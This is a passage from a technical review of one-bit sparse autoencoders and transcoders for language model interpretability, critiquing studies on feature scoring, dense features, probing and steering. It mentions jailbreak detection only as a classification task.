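When the same rule is used for every model, the binary model has the lowest average score of the three in each layer. Even with its more generous filter, it does not beat the top-k baseline. The filtered results also contain an error. For Llama 3.2-3B, they list 6,805 interpretable features among the 5,700 kept, but 6,805 is the count before filtering.

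The filtering also inflates the average score, because the same few tests are used to select the features and to score them. Suppose all 5,464 scored features at layer 11 were equally good, with a 38% chance of a yes on each of eight tests. Keeping the 3,500 with the highest scores would still raise the average from 0.38 to 0.48. Scoring the selected features again on new tokens would remove this effect.

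Cho and colleagues also offer a better comparison. They sort each model's features by score and plot the average score of the best $n$ features for each $n$. The binary model's curve is above the others in most cases, so it seems to have more high-scoring features in absolute terms. Its advantage is partly due to having more scored features to choose from, 5,464 at layer 11 against 3,417 for top-k. The selection effect applies here too.

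Some of the binary model's low scores are clearly too low. One feature fires on tokens that end in "em", such as the first part of "trembled" and of "lemme". The explainer described the feature as related to trembling or shaking, and it scored zero. A person could easily describe this feature from its tokens, but language models often struggle with spelling. Other low scorers fire on word fragments, or on function words in similar contexts, with no obvious common meaning.

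Cho and colleagues argue that such features are harder to extract, and that finding them is evidence of a stronger method. They compared three high-scoring features with three low-scoring ones, using a two-dimensional map of the hidden states. The states that activate the high-scoring features form clear clusters, while those that activate the low-scoring ones are scattered. The states would also be scattered for a feature with no consistent meaning, so the map does not distinguish subtle features from meaningless ones.

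### Whether strength makes the test harder

On/off features might score well simply because the judge has less to predict. That would be a real concern with simulation. If a judge knows exactly when a continuous feature is on but nothing about its strength, the correlation between its predictions and the true values is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-p)\,\mu^2}{\sigma^2 + (1-p)\,\mu^2}}$$

where $p$ is the share of test cases in which the feature is on, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread of its strength when on. For exponential strengths and a balanced test, this is 0.58. The same judge would score 1 on a binary feature. Smith and colleagues also had their judge estimate strengths, in rounded steps, so their scores would favour binary features in a similar way.

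But neither one-bit paper uses such a test. Detection, fuzzing and ComSem all use yes-or-no questions, for continuous features as well as binary ones. The widely used benchmark SAEBench does too. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the SAEBench score as the share of the judge's yes-or-no predictions that are correct.

Strength can still affect the result through the explainer. Paulo and colleagues give the explainer the strength of each active token. For a continuous feature, this could lead it to describe the strongest examples and neglect the rest. They found that descriptions based only on top examples wrongly matched fewer inactive passages but missed more weak activations. For a binary feature, the listed strengths would all be 1, so they would not lead the explainer to favour some examples over others.

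Apart from this, removing activation strength can help only if training changes which tokens a feature fires on. The higher unweighted scores in Quirke and colleagues' experiments must therefore come mostly from changes in where features fire. A useful control would be a continuous coder that ignores, say, the weakest 30% of each feature's activations. If it scored as well as the binary coder, the gain would come from dropping weak activations, which does not require one-bit training.

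The two papers may also disagree because they treat weak activations differently. Quirke and colleagues test continuous features on all activation deciles, including the weak activations that are hardest to describe. ComSem records a token only under its ten highest-ranked features, so it tests continuous features mainly where they activate strongly. This hides the weakness that binary features were meant to fix, and the top-k baseline has the higher average score in Cho and colleagues' results.

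Cho and colleagues also tested decoding with more than one bit per feature, which allows a comparison within a single method. At layer 11, with GPT-4.1 mini as judge, the average score was 0.360 with one bit per feature, 0.371 with two, 0.391 with three and 0.376 with four. The number of interpretable features fell from 3,882 to 2,029. Restoring some information about activation strength did not lower the average score, though the models with more bits also had fewer scored features and larger encoders.

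## Features that fire on most tokens

Dense features are the main reason Quirke and colleagues advise against binary coders. They measured firing rates over 10 million tokens for two skip-transcoders on layer 9 of SmolLM2-135M, one binary and one continuous. No feature in the continuous coder was active on more than 10% of tokens. The binary coder had more features that fired very often, and the most frequent one was active on over half of all tokens. One such feature fired throughout passages on dieting, a cyclone and the US Capitol's visitor centre, and they could find no meaning in it. Features like this lowered the binary coders' frequency-weighted scores.

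By contrast, Cho and colleagues report that their binary autoencoder has no dense features. They plot how often each feature is active at layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B. The binary model's features cluster at low frequencies, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder has a long tail of frequent ones. They draw the same conclusion from their plots for layers 5, 9 and 14.

Both findings could be true because the two binary designs differ. Cho and colleagues penalise entropy, while Quirke and colleagues instead fix the number of active features per token. The two groups may also have counted activity differently.

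### What counts as active

Quirke and colleagues count a feature as active when its bit is 1. Cho and colleagues do not define activity for their frequency plot. In the short Japanese version of the paper, 趙 and colleagues define a token's active features as the ten with the highest burstiness, which measures how far a bit is from its average, and then present the frequency plot. In the longer paper, Cho and colleagues use the same top ten in their interpretability test and credit the suppression of dense features partly to the burstiness rescaling. The plot therefore probably shows how often each feature ranks in the top ten, not how often its bit is 1.

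In a diagram by 趙 and colleagues, four bits have averages of 0.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and the first, second and fourth are on for a given token. Before the logarithm, the four bits score 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, so the third bit outranks the second and fourth even though it is off.

Suppose that on every token the tenth-highest score is 0.95. The plotted frequency then depends on the firing rate as follows:

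| Share of tokens with the bit on | Score when on | Score when off | Plotted frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.98 | 2% |

No feature can have a plotted frequency above 5% here, regardless of its bit values. A cut-off this high is plausible because, if the 8,192 features fired on an average of just 1% of tokens, about 82 would be on for a typical token, and ten rare ones would be enough to fill all ten places. More generally, a feature can be plotted as active on more than 10% of tokens only if, on at least that many tokens, fewer than ten other features score above 0.9.

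Counting this way is defensible when a bit is nearly always on. A bit that is on for 98% of tokens marks a rare event by switching off, so it carries as little information as one that is on for 2%. This reasoning does not apply to a bit that is on for 60% of tokens, which is dense whichever state is called "on". A histogram of the raw averages would settle the question, and Cho and colleagues already calculate these averages to measure burstiness.

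The comparison model is also a problem. In Quirke and colleagues' experiment, the continuous coder used top-k and had no dense features to remove. If the "typical" autoencoder in Cho and colleagues' plot is their ReLU baseline, its sparsity penalty was so weak that it may have nearly copied its input, which would make many of its features dense by either way of counting.

### What the entropy penalty does to a frequent bit

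The entropy penalty is less effective against dense features than Cho and colleagues suggest. Take any feature in their autoencoder, reverse the sign of its encoder weights and its decoder vector $d$, and add $d$ to the output bias. The new bit is $1 - b$, and the output is

$$(b_{\text{out}} + d) + (1 - b)(-d) = b_{\text{out}} + b\,d$$

which is what it was before. A feature that was on for 10% of tokens is now on for 90%. Its full entropy is unchanged, and its covariances with other features only change sign, which the penalty ignores. The total loss is therefore identical for the two versions, or even lower for the one that is on for 90% of tokens if training used the entropy formula as published.

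Without an encoder bias, about half of the features should be on for more than half of tokens when training starts. The penalties then push these features further towards always being on, so the trained model may contain many features that are on for most tokens. Ranking features by burstiness would mostly leave these out of the plot. These are predictions from the equations, since Cho and colleagues do not report raw firing rates.

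The penalties can reduce the number of bits that fire on about half of tokens, which have the most entropy. This could be a real difference between the designs, because the loss of the top-k binary coder has no similar term.

### What a fixed k does

In a top-k coder, the firing rates of all features add up to $k$, or slightly less when some selected pre-activations are not positive. With 32 active features out of 32,768, the average rate is about 0.1%, but a single feature can still fire on most tokens. Smith and colleagues make this point about top-k autoencoders and about JumpReLU autoencoders, whose usual sparsity penalty depends only on the average firing rate.

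A fixed $k$ alone cannot explain the dense features, because the continuous coder also had a fixed $k$ and none of its features fired on more than 10% of tokens. But a fixed $k$ could cause them in combination with binary values. When a token needs fewer than $k$ features, a continuous coder can give the extra ones strengths close to zero, but a binary coder has to add each selected feature's full vector. The least harmful extra feature is one that fires on most tokens, because the output bias can cancel most of its contribution.

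If this is what happens, the dense features are mostly padding. Quirke and colleagues' removal test seems to count against that, because dense features tend to score low, and removing low-scoring features affected the language model about as much as removing most others. But the test set features to zero, and removing a nearly constant contribution shifts the output on almost every token even if the feature carries no information. Replacing each feature with its average value would distinguish padding from features that carry information. Another test would be to fix the number of active features only on average over a batch, which removes the need for padding.

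### The argument that polysemanticity is ineliminable

Quirke and colleagues set out to remove the meaningless weak activations of continuous features, but found meaningless dense features instead. They hypothesize that training moves the information from the low activation deciles into the dense features. If so, polysemanticity may be impossible to eliminate, and any attempt to decompose activations fully into interpretable features is misguided. They connect this with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, who argued that the mind is not built from logical atoms. They say they suspect this but cannot prove it.

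The argument holds only if weak activations carry information needed for reconstruction. This is plausible, since training a continuous coder on reconstruction error would do little to encourage weak activations that didn't reduce that error.

This explanation also requires the dense features to carry the information held in a continuous coder's weak activations, which nobody has tested. A rough count suggests that a few dense features could not carry much of it. Suppose a continuous coder has 32 active features per token, and we record only whether each activation falls in its feature's bottom three deciles. That takes up to 0.88 bits per feature, or 28 bits per token. A binary feature can carry at most one bit, and only if it is active on half of tokens, so recording this would take at least 28 such features. On average, 14 of them would be active on each token, out of the 32 active features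 allowed. The count would be lower if weak activations tended to occur together. A direct test would run both coders on the same text and measure how well the dense bits predict the continuous coder's weak activations.

A dense feature can be uninterpretable without being polysemantic. Quirke and colleagues judge dense features by their activating examples and by automated scores based on those examples. A feature can look meaningless by both measures because it responds to several unrelated things, or because it tracks one thing that is not visible in individual tokens.

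The conclusion is about neural activations in general, but the evidence comes from one way of encoding them. Quirke and colleagues' results on SmolLM2-1.7B fit that conclusion poorly. The binary coder had the higher weighted score on both tests, so the dense features did not cancel the gain in interpretability in that one run. Their proposal to mix binary and continuous features also suggests a narrower reading. If a mixed coder had neither meaningless weak activations nor meaningless dense features, the on/off format would have been the cause of the binary coder's dense features.

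### One quantity, several frequent bits

Dense features could each look meaningless but have a simple meaning together. For example, suppose the target vector contains a component that grows steadily from 0 at the start of a text to 1 at the end. A binary coder could represent it with three features that switch on after a quarter, a half and three quarters of the text. Each feature adds 0.25 in the same direction, and the output bias adds 0.125.

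| Part of the text | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Second quarter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Third quarter | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Last quarter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

The three features fire on 75%, 50% and 25% of tokens, and explain 94% of the component's variance. Together they act as a position counter, and position is a single concept. Feature B could still look polysemantic, because an explainer shown short passages where it is on would find recipes, court rulings and computer code with nothing in common.

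A continuous coder could represent the same component with one dense feature. It could also do so without one, by making the active features slightly stronger later in the text, if their decoder vectors have a small component in the right direction. This second method would fit Quirke and colleagues' finding that only the binary coder has dense features, and their idea that information moves out of the strengths.

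In their skip-transcoders, dense bits would be needed only for graded quantities that the linear path cannot carry.

### Causes that lie in the training

The dense features might also come from how Quirke and colleagues trained the binary coder. They mention limited dictionary size and dead features as reasons their results might change.

If the dictionary is too small for a binary code, a few broad features may have to replace many narrow ones. If so, a larger dictionary should have fewer dense features. Quirke and colleagues warn that training a dictionary of the best size might take too much compute, and that a dictionary with no size limit would give every example in the dataset its own feature.

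When some features are dead, the live ones fire more often because they share the same number of activations among fewer features. This effect is too small to explain a firing rate of 50% by itself. With $k = 32$ and 32,768 features, the average firing rate of the live features is 1% if 90% of features are dead, and it reaches 10% only if 99% are dead.

The optimiser is a more interesting possible cause. Quirke and colleagues appear to have trained both coders in the firing-rate comparison with Adam. But their binary autoencoders suffered index collapse under Adam, which is the extreme case of density, and the binary skip-transcoder could have a mild form of the same fault. In the SmolLM2-1.7B run, which used Signum, the binary coder came out ahead after weighting. This is only a hint, because they do not report firing rates for that run.

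The straight-through estimator could make dense features persist once they form. The sigmoid's derivative is tiny far from zero, so a feature whose pre-activation is high on most tokens would receive almost no gradient to switch it off, even where it increases the error. In a continuous coder, the gradient through an active feature does not shrink this way. The GroupMax coders use a different estimator and would be a natural comparison, but Quirke and colleagues publish no firing rates for them either.

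### Dense features in continuous coders

Continuous coders can have dense features too, and there is good evidence that some of these are useful. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied JumpReLU and top-k autoencoders, mostly on the language model Gemma 2 2B, and called a feature dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens.

Their main experiment tested whether dense features come from the training procedure or from the activations. They took a top-k autoencoder for layer 25, found the subspace spanned by the decoder vectors of its dense features, and removed that subspace from the activation vectors. A new autoencoder trained on what remained learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed a subspace spanned by an equal number of other features, the new autoencoder still learned dense features. The result held for dictionaries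 of 16,384 and 32,768 features. The number of dense features levelled off early in training and stayed there.

Most of the dense features came in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder vectors. Because feature strengths cannot be negative, a continuous coder needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper on the same phenomenon, adds that the two features in a pair are never active together. It also reports that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find the same dense subspace but different dense features within it. The subspace therefore seems to be a property of the language model, while the individual features seem to be partly arbitrary choices of axes, which would make them hard to label one by one.

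Sun and colleagues nevertheless identified what several kinds of dense feature do:

- Some track the token's position in the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text, much like the counter in the example above.
- Some raise or lower the probability of all next tokens that begin with a certain letter. At layer 25 these made up 20% of the dense features.
- Some lie in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. These made up 40% of the dense features at layer 25, and their activating tokens show no clear pattern. Removing one such feature's direction changed how spread out the model's predictions were, and the change was much smaller when Sun and colleagues froze the model's final normalisation. The model apparently uses this direction to adjust its confidence.
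- Some respond to whole stretches of text about one subject, but the subject differs between texts. One opposite pair separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

The last kind is the most relevant to Quirke and colleagues' argument, because it would look polysemantic to anyone who compared examples from several texts. Sun and colleagues tested it by pushing the model's activations towards one member of a pair and using a language model to judge which member's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the judgement was inconclusive in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that these features mark whichever subject is currently active, but cannot rule out that the features mark a general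 property that is hard to describe.

They explain fewer than half of the dense features, and suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. Their results may not carry over to the top-k binary coder. They studied the model's main activation vectors, whereas Quirke and colleagues predicted the output of feedforward blocks in a much smaller model, where the continuous coder found no dense features. One could still repeat their experiment there by removing the subspace of the binary coder's dense features from the target and training a new binary coder. If dense features came back, binarisation or its training would be the likely cause.

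Cho and colleagues reconstruct the same kind of activation vector as Sun and colleagues. If Llama's vectors also contain dense directions, an autoencoder with no dense features would have either missed these directions or split them across several features, so the absence of dense features would not clearly be an advantage.

### Penalising high firing rates

Smith and colleagues tried to remove dense features from JumpReLU autoencoders by changing the sparsity penalty. The standard one, averaged over a batch, is $\lambda \sum_i p_i$, where $p_i$ is the firing rate of feature $i$. One feature that is on for half of tokens costs as much as 50 features that are each on for 1%. They added a squared term:

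$$\lambda \sum_i \Big(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\Big)$$

The constant $p_0$ is the firing rate at which the two terms are equal. The table uses $p_0 = 10\%$ and leaves out the weight $\lambda$. The last column gives the full entropy for comparison.

| Firing rate | Standard penalty | With the squared term | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
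| 90% | 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.47 |

The squared term barely affects rare features but heavily penalizes dense ones. Unlike entropy, it keeps rising as the firing rate approaches 100%.

Smith and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated dense features and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard penalty at the same number of active features, but compared well with top-k and gated autoencoders. Frequency-weighted interpretability tended to improve, although gated autoencoders scored best when few features were active. When many features were already active, the scores rose as more became active, and Smith and colleagues could not explain why.

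They were unsure whether this was progress, because the penalty might simply split each dense feature into several less frequent ones that are just as hard to interpret. A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a separate post of the same work, objected that if dense features are the axes of a dense subspace, splitting them could raise interpretability scores while moving the dictionary away from what the model represents. Sun and colleagues' experiment, published a few months later, strengthens this objection.

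Still, the trial is evidence against a strict version of Quirke and colleagues' claim. If uninterpretable information always had to reappear somewhere, removing dense features should have made reconstruction much worse or the other features harder to interpret. Neither happened on the measures Smith and colleagues used, though splitting could have hidden some of the harm.

The penalty would have to change to work in a top-k binary coder, where the firing rates always add up to about $k$. This makes the first term constant, so only the squared term has any effect. Smith and colleagues advise against a purely squared penalty. At a fixed average rate, it narrows the spread of firing rates, which removes rare features as well as dense ones. Penalizing only rates above, say, 10% would avoid this. If the coder then reconstructed almost as well as before, without many new features firing just below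 that limit, its dense features were probably a by-product of training.

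## Probing, classification and steering with on/off features

A coder that reconstructs poorly and has some meaningless features can still be useful if its other features help with a task. To test this, Quirke and colleagues used their features to classify text, and Cho and colleagues used theirs to steer a language model. One-bit features did better in both tests, but the tests are small and some of the differences may be noise.

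### Sparse probing by layer

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as the language of a text, from a model's internal state. A sparse probe uses only a few of an autoencoder's features, so it does well only if those few carry most of the information about the property. For example, a probe can recognise French almost perfectly from a single feature that fires only on French text, but a probe limited to five features will miss much of the information if it is spread across 200.

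Quirke and colleagues ran SAEBench's sparse probing test on skip-transcoders with $k = 32$, trained on SmolLM2-135M. The table gives the mean and standard error over three training runs. "Gumbel" is the GroupMax variant.

| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Binary, Gumbel | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 ± 1.7 | 64.5 ± 1.7 | 69.5 ± 1.0 | 69.1 ± 2.1 | 64.0 ± 0.5 |
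| 9 | 60.3 ± 0.4 | 66.9 ± 3.5 | 67.6 ± 0.2 | 60.4 ± 0.7 | 67.8 ± 1.5 |
| 18 | 64.7 ± 2.1 | 68.2 ± 1.0 | 68.7 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 0.5 | 68.9 ± 0.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 ± 0.6 | 76.4 ± 0.8 | 76.8 ± 0.2 | 74.5 ± 0.5 | 77.3 ± 0.4 |

Before fine-tuning, the binary coder scores lower than the continuous one at layer 0 but higher at the other three layers, and its average over the four layers is 69.0, against 67.3. After fine-tuning, it still scores lower at layer 0. The table therefore supports neither part of Quirke and colleagues' statement in the text that binary coders did worse than continuous ones until fine-tuning reversed the order.

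The Gumbel variant scores at least as high as the continuous coder in every layer, including layer 0. Its features are also on/off, so the plain binary coder's low score at layer 0 probably comes from its training or its top-k step rather than the lack of activation strengths. Quirke and colleagues list the Gumbel variant among those they fine-tuned but do not label its column as fine-tuned, so it is unclear whether those scores are from before or after fine-tuning.

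### Fine-tuning on the model's predictions

Ordinary training rewards a transcoder for matching a component's output, including parts of the output that later layers ignore. Fine-tuning with a KL-divergence loss, which Quirke and colleagues take from work by Adam Karvonen, rewards it for preserving the language model's predictions. The loss compares the patched model's next-token probabilities $Q$ with the original model's probabilities $P$. In its usual form, the divergence is

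$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. If the original model gives three tokens 70%, 20% and 10%, and the patched model gives them 50%, 30% and 20%, the divergence is 0.085. Training then adjusts the transcoder to lower the average divergence.

This can help the language model work with a transcoder in place, but it hardly changed the probing scores, which moved by −0.5 to +0.9 points for the binary coder and by −0.3 to +1.7 for the continuous one. The small change is not surprising, since nothing in the loss favors concentrating a concept in a few features.

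### Which differences are larger than the noise

With three runs per coder, a difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error to pass the usual 5% significance test. The next table applies this threshold to the binary coder's lead over the continuous one, using the two coders' combined standard error.

| Layer | Lead before fine-tuning | Standard error | Lead after fine-tuning | Standard error |
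|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.9 | 2.4 | −5.1 | 2.2 |
| 9 | +6.6 | 3.5 | +7.4 | 1.7 |
| 18 | +3.5 | 2.3 | +2.5 | 1.0 |
| 27 | +1.7 | 1.0 | +2.8 | 0.6 |

None of the differences passes before fine-tuning, but the leads at layers 9 and 27 pass afterward. The Gumbel variant's lead over the continuous coder also passes at those two layers, against both the original and the fine-tuned version.

Goodfire measured the noise in sparse probing more directly, as part of its work on low-precision training. It scored ordinary sparse autoencoders on 113 classification tasks by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. Scores varied by 0.0056 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.0040 on Qwen2.5-3B between training runs that differed only in random seed. Two runs with identical settings differed by 0.0084, even though the autoencoders were nearly the same, with explained variance only 0.0001 apart. Most of the variation therefore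 came from fitting the probes. In a comparison of twelve autoencoders of different widths and training lengths, the smallest detectable difference was 0.0284.

On a 0 to 100 scale, that is 2.8 points, the same as the binary coder's lead at layer 27 after fine-tuning. By this standard, the differences at layers 0 and 9 would be large enough to detect, but the difference at layer 18 would not.

But Goodfire's results are only a rough benchmark here, because Goodfire used larger language models, ordinary autoencoders and probably a different set of tasks. Quirke and colleagues also do not say whether their scores are AUROCs or accuracies, or how many features each probe could use. Their results seem noisier too. A standard error of 3.5 over three runs implies that single runs varied by about 6 points, roughly ten times the variation that Goodfire found between seeds. Quirke and colleagues' own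 error bars are the better guide, and they suggest that the binary coder's advantage is reasonably secure only at layers 9 and 27, after fine-tuning. Fitting several probes to each trained coder would show how much of the noise comes from the coders.

### Why a classifier can do without activation strength

Binary coders can match or beat continuous ones at probing, even though they reconstruct activations less accurately. Research on networks with an expand-and-sparsify layer suggests why. This layer multiplies its input by a matrix to get a much longer vector and keeps only the $k$ largest entries, as the encoder of a top-k autoencoder does. The network's output weights then predict a label instead of reconstructing the input.

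Asghari, Ram and Sinha (2026), in *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations*, trained expand-and-sparsify layers on 73 tabular classification tasks. They tried eight widths, from 1 to 256 times the length of the input, with at most 10% of units active. They trained each layer once with real-valued strengths and once with bits, using a straight-through estimator for the latter. Switching to bits changed median accuracy by at most 0.05 points at any width, and their equivalence tests indicated that any loss in accuracy was below half a point.

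Asghari and colleagues repeated the comparison on 48 regression tasks, where the layer has to predict a number. Using bits lowered $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the prediction explains, by 0.010 to 0.038 at every width. A layer of bits therefore does slightly worse at regression, though it loses almost nothing at classification. Reconstruction is closer to regression, since a coder has to predict hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token.

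Suppose a feature for praise has strengths of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 on three positive film reviews, and 0 on the negative ones. A classifier that labels a review positive when the feature exceeds 0.5 gets every review right, whether it uses the strengths or just on/off bits. But when reconstructing the strengths, a single bit must give all three positive reviews the same value. The best choice is 1.0, which gives an average squared error of 0.11 on those reviews. These deviations don't affect the classifier because none of them moves its score across the decision boundary, whereas squared error counts every deviation.

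Strength matters more when pieces of evidence conflict. If a review contains mild praise and harsh criticism, the praise and criticism features are both on, and the bits alone do not show which is stronger. The classifier would need further features, such as one that fires only on harsh criticism.

Goodfire's results show that a probing score can depend very little on reconstruction. Storing the optimiser's running averages in 8 bits lowered the score on Gemma by 0.0027, a difference too small for the benchmark to detect, but it made the reconstruction error 23 times as large on the unusually large activations at the start of a sequence. Few tokens have such large activations, so they barely affect a probe trained on ordinary text.

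Asghari and colleagues also tested layers with the same block structure as GroupMax. With bits, these layers lost 0.25 points at the narrowest width and nothing measurable at the other widths. This is consistent with the Gumbel variant's good probing scores, though the two experiments have little else in common.

Some parts of their setup make bits look better than they might in a one-bit sparse autoencoder. They train the encoder on the class labels, so it can learn units whose on/off boundary matches the classes, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. They also chose $k$ on validation data for each configuration, which may have let the binary layers compensate for missing strengths with more active units. Finally, they scaled inputs and encoder weights to length one, so every pre-activation lies between −1 and 1, where the sigmoid's derivative stays between 0.20 and 0.25.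 This would prevent gradients from vanishing far from the threshold, which can happen in both one-bit designs.

### Rounding after training

A classifier can also get on/off features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, took published autoencoders for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and did no further training on them. For each text, they rounded each feature's total strength over all $n$ tokens to a bit:

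$$F_i = \sum_{t=1}^{n} f_{t,i}, \qquad b_i = \begin{cases} 1 & F_i > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A logistic regression on these bits then classified the text. The tasks included detecting jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards), harmful requests and toxic comments in five languages.

The bits gave better results than either word counts or a probe on the language model's hidden state. That probe used only the last token, while the bits drew on the whole text, so part of their advantage over it may come from using more of the text. Gallifant and colleagues also tried keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest features at each token. With real-valued totals, this sometimes beat the bits, usually by a small margin, but rounding those totals could make the results worse. They chose bits from the full set of features as their default, partly because this avoids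 selecting the strongest ones. They plot the scores without listing them, so the effect of rounding is hard to state exactly.

With this threshold, a feature that fires at 0.1 on eleven tokens gets a 1, but one that fires at 0.9 on a single token gets a 0. Longer texts also tend to have more features above the threshold, whatever their topic.

This kind of rounding discards more information than a one-bit coder does. In a text of 200 tokens, a one-bit coder can still show whether a feature fired on 3 tokens or on 150. Gallifant and colleagues keep one bit per feature for the whole text, so both cases could look the same, but their classifier still works. In many sparse probing tests, the probe receives each feature's average over the tokens of a text. For a one-bit coder, that average is the fraction of tokens on which the feature fired, so the probe gets graded information even though each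 activation is binary.

Rounding after training would also be a useful control for the probing results of Quirke and colleagues. They could set each active feature of their continuous skip-transcoder to 1 and probe the resulting bits. If the scores rose to match the binary coder's, the advantage would come from the on/off format, and researchers could get it without worse reconstruction. If the scores stayed lower, training with bits must have produced features that match the tested concepts better.

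### Steering with a difference of averages

Steering means adding a vector to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. Cho and colleagues tested whether their features could reproduce the effect of solved examples in a prompt. They used film reviews that the model had to classify by sentiment, and proceeded as follows:

1. They collected the last token's hidden state at layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B for 512 prompts with eight solved examples and 512 prompts with none.
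2. They encoded all the states and averaged each feature over the two sets. For a one-bit feature, these averages are its firing rates $p_i^{(8)}$ and $p_i^{(0)}$.
3. They kept the set $T$ of 256 features whose averages differed most and built the vector below, in which $\gamma$ sets the strength of the intervention.
4. They added this vector to the last token's state at the same layer for new prompts without examples, and measured accuracy.

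$$v = \gamma \sum_{i \in T} \big(p_i^{(8)} - p_i^{(0)}\big)\, d_i$$

They report that the vector from the binary autoencoder improved accuracy more than the vectors from the other autoencoders. They present this as a case study, which covers one task, one layer and one model, and the baselines use the untuned settings discussed earlier.

The vector also gives the binary features fractional weights. A feature that is on for 90% of prompts with examples and 20% of prompts without them contributes 0.7 of its decoder vector. If Cho and colleagues had kept all the features and the autoencoder reconstructed every state exactly, the output bias would cancel and $v/\gamma$ would equal the difference between the average hidden states of the two sets. This difference can be calculated without an autoencoder, so it is the natural baseline for this test. Steering accuracy depends largely on how well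 the 256 chosen features approximate it, unless leaving out the others removes something that hurts accuracy.

Ranking features by the difference in their average strength does not treat the models equally. In a continuous coder, strength and decoder length are interchangeable, so a feature with small strengths and a long decoder vector can miss the top 256 despite a large effect on the output. A one-bit feature's average can differ by at most 1, however long its decoder vector is. Multiplying the difference by the decoder vector length before ranking would remove this problem. The strength $\gamma$ would also need separate tuning for each autoencoder, because the resulting vectors can differ in length.

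The same vector goes into every test prompt, so it cannot contain information about any particular review. It could raise accuracy by indicating that the task is to judge sentiment, or by making the model answer with one of the two labels. Neither effect would show that a single feature gives precise control over the model's behaviour.

### Interpretability and effect on predictions

The closest evidence on individual features comes from the removal test described earlier, in which Quirke and colleagues found little relation between a feature's interpretability score and its effect on next-token loss, except at the very top. They used a binary skip-transcoder at layer 9 of SmolLM2-135M and 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

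The groups were matched by number of activations, so the test compares the effect per activation, not per feature. One feature that fires on 10% of tokens counts as much as 100 features that each fire on 0.1%. Removing the frequent feature would therefore do about as much damage as removing all 100 rare ones, even if people could easily describe only the rare ones.

Removing equal numbers of activations can still change the output by different amounts, because the decoder vectors of a skip-transcoder can have different lengths. If the features with the highest scores have longer decoder vectors than the others, this alone could explain why removing them did more harm. Quirke and colleagues do not report these lengths. They also did not run the test on a continuous coder, so it is unknown whether making activations on/off changes the relation between how well a person can describe a feature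 and how much the language model depends on it.
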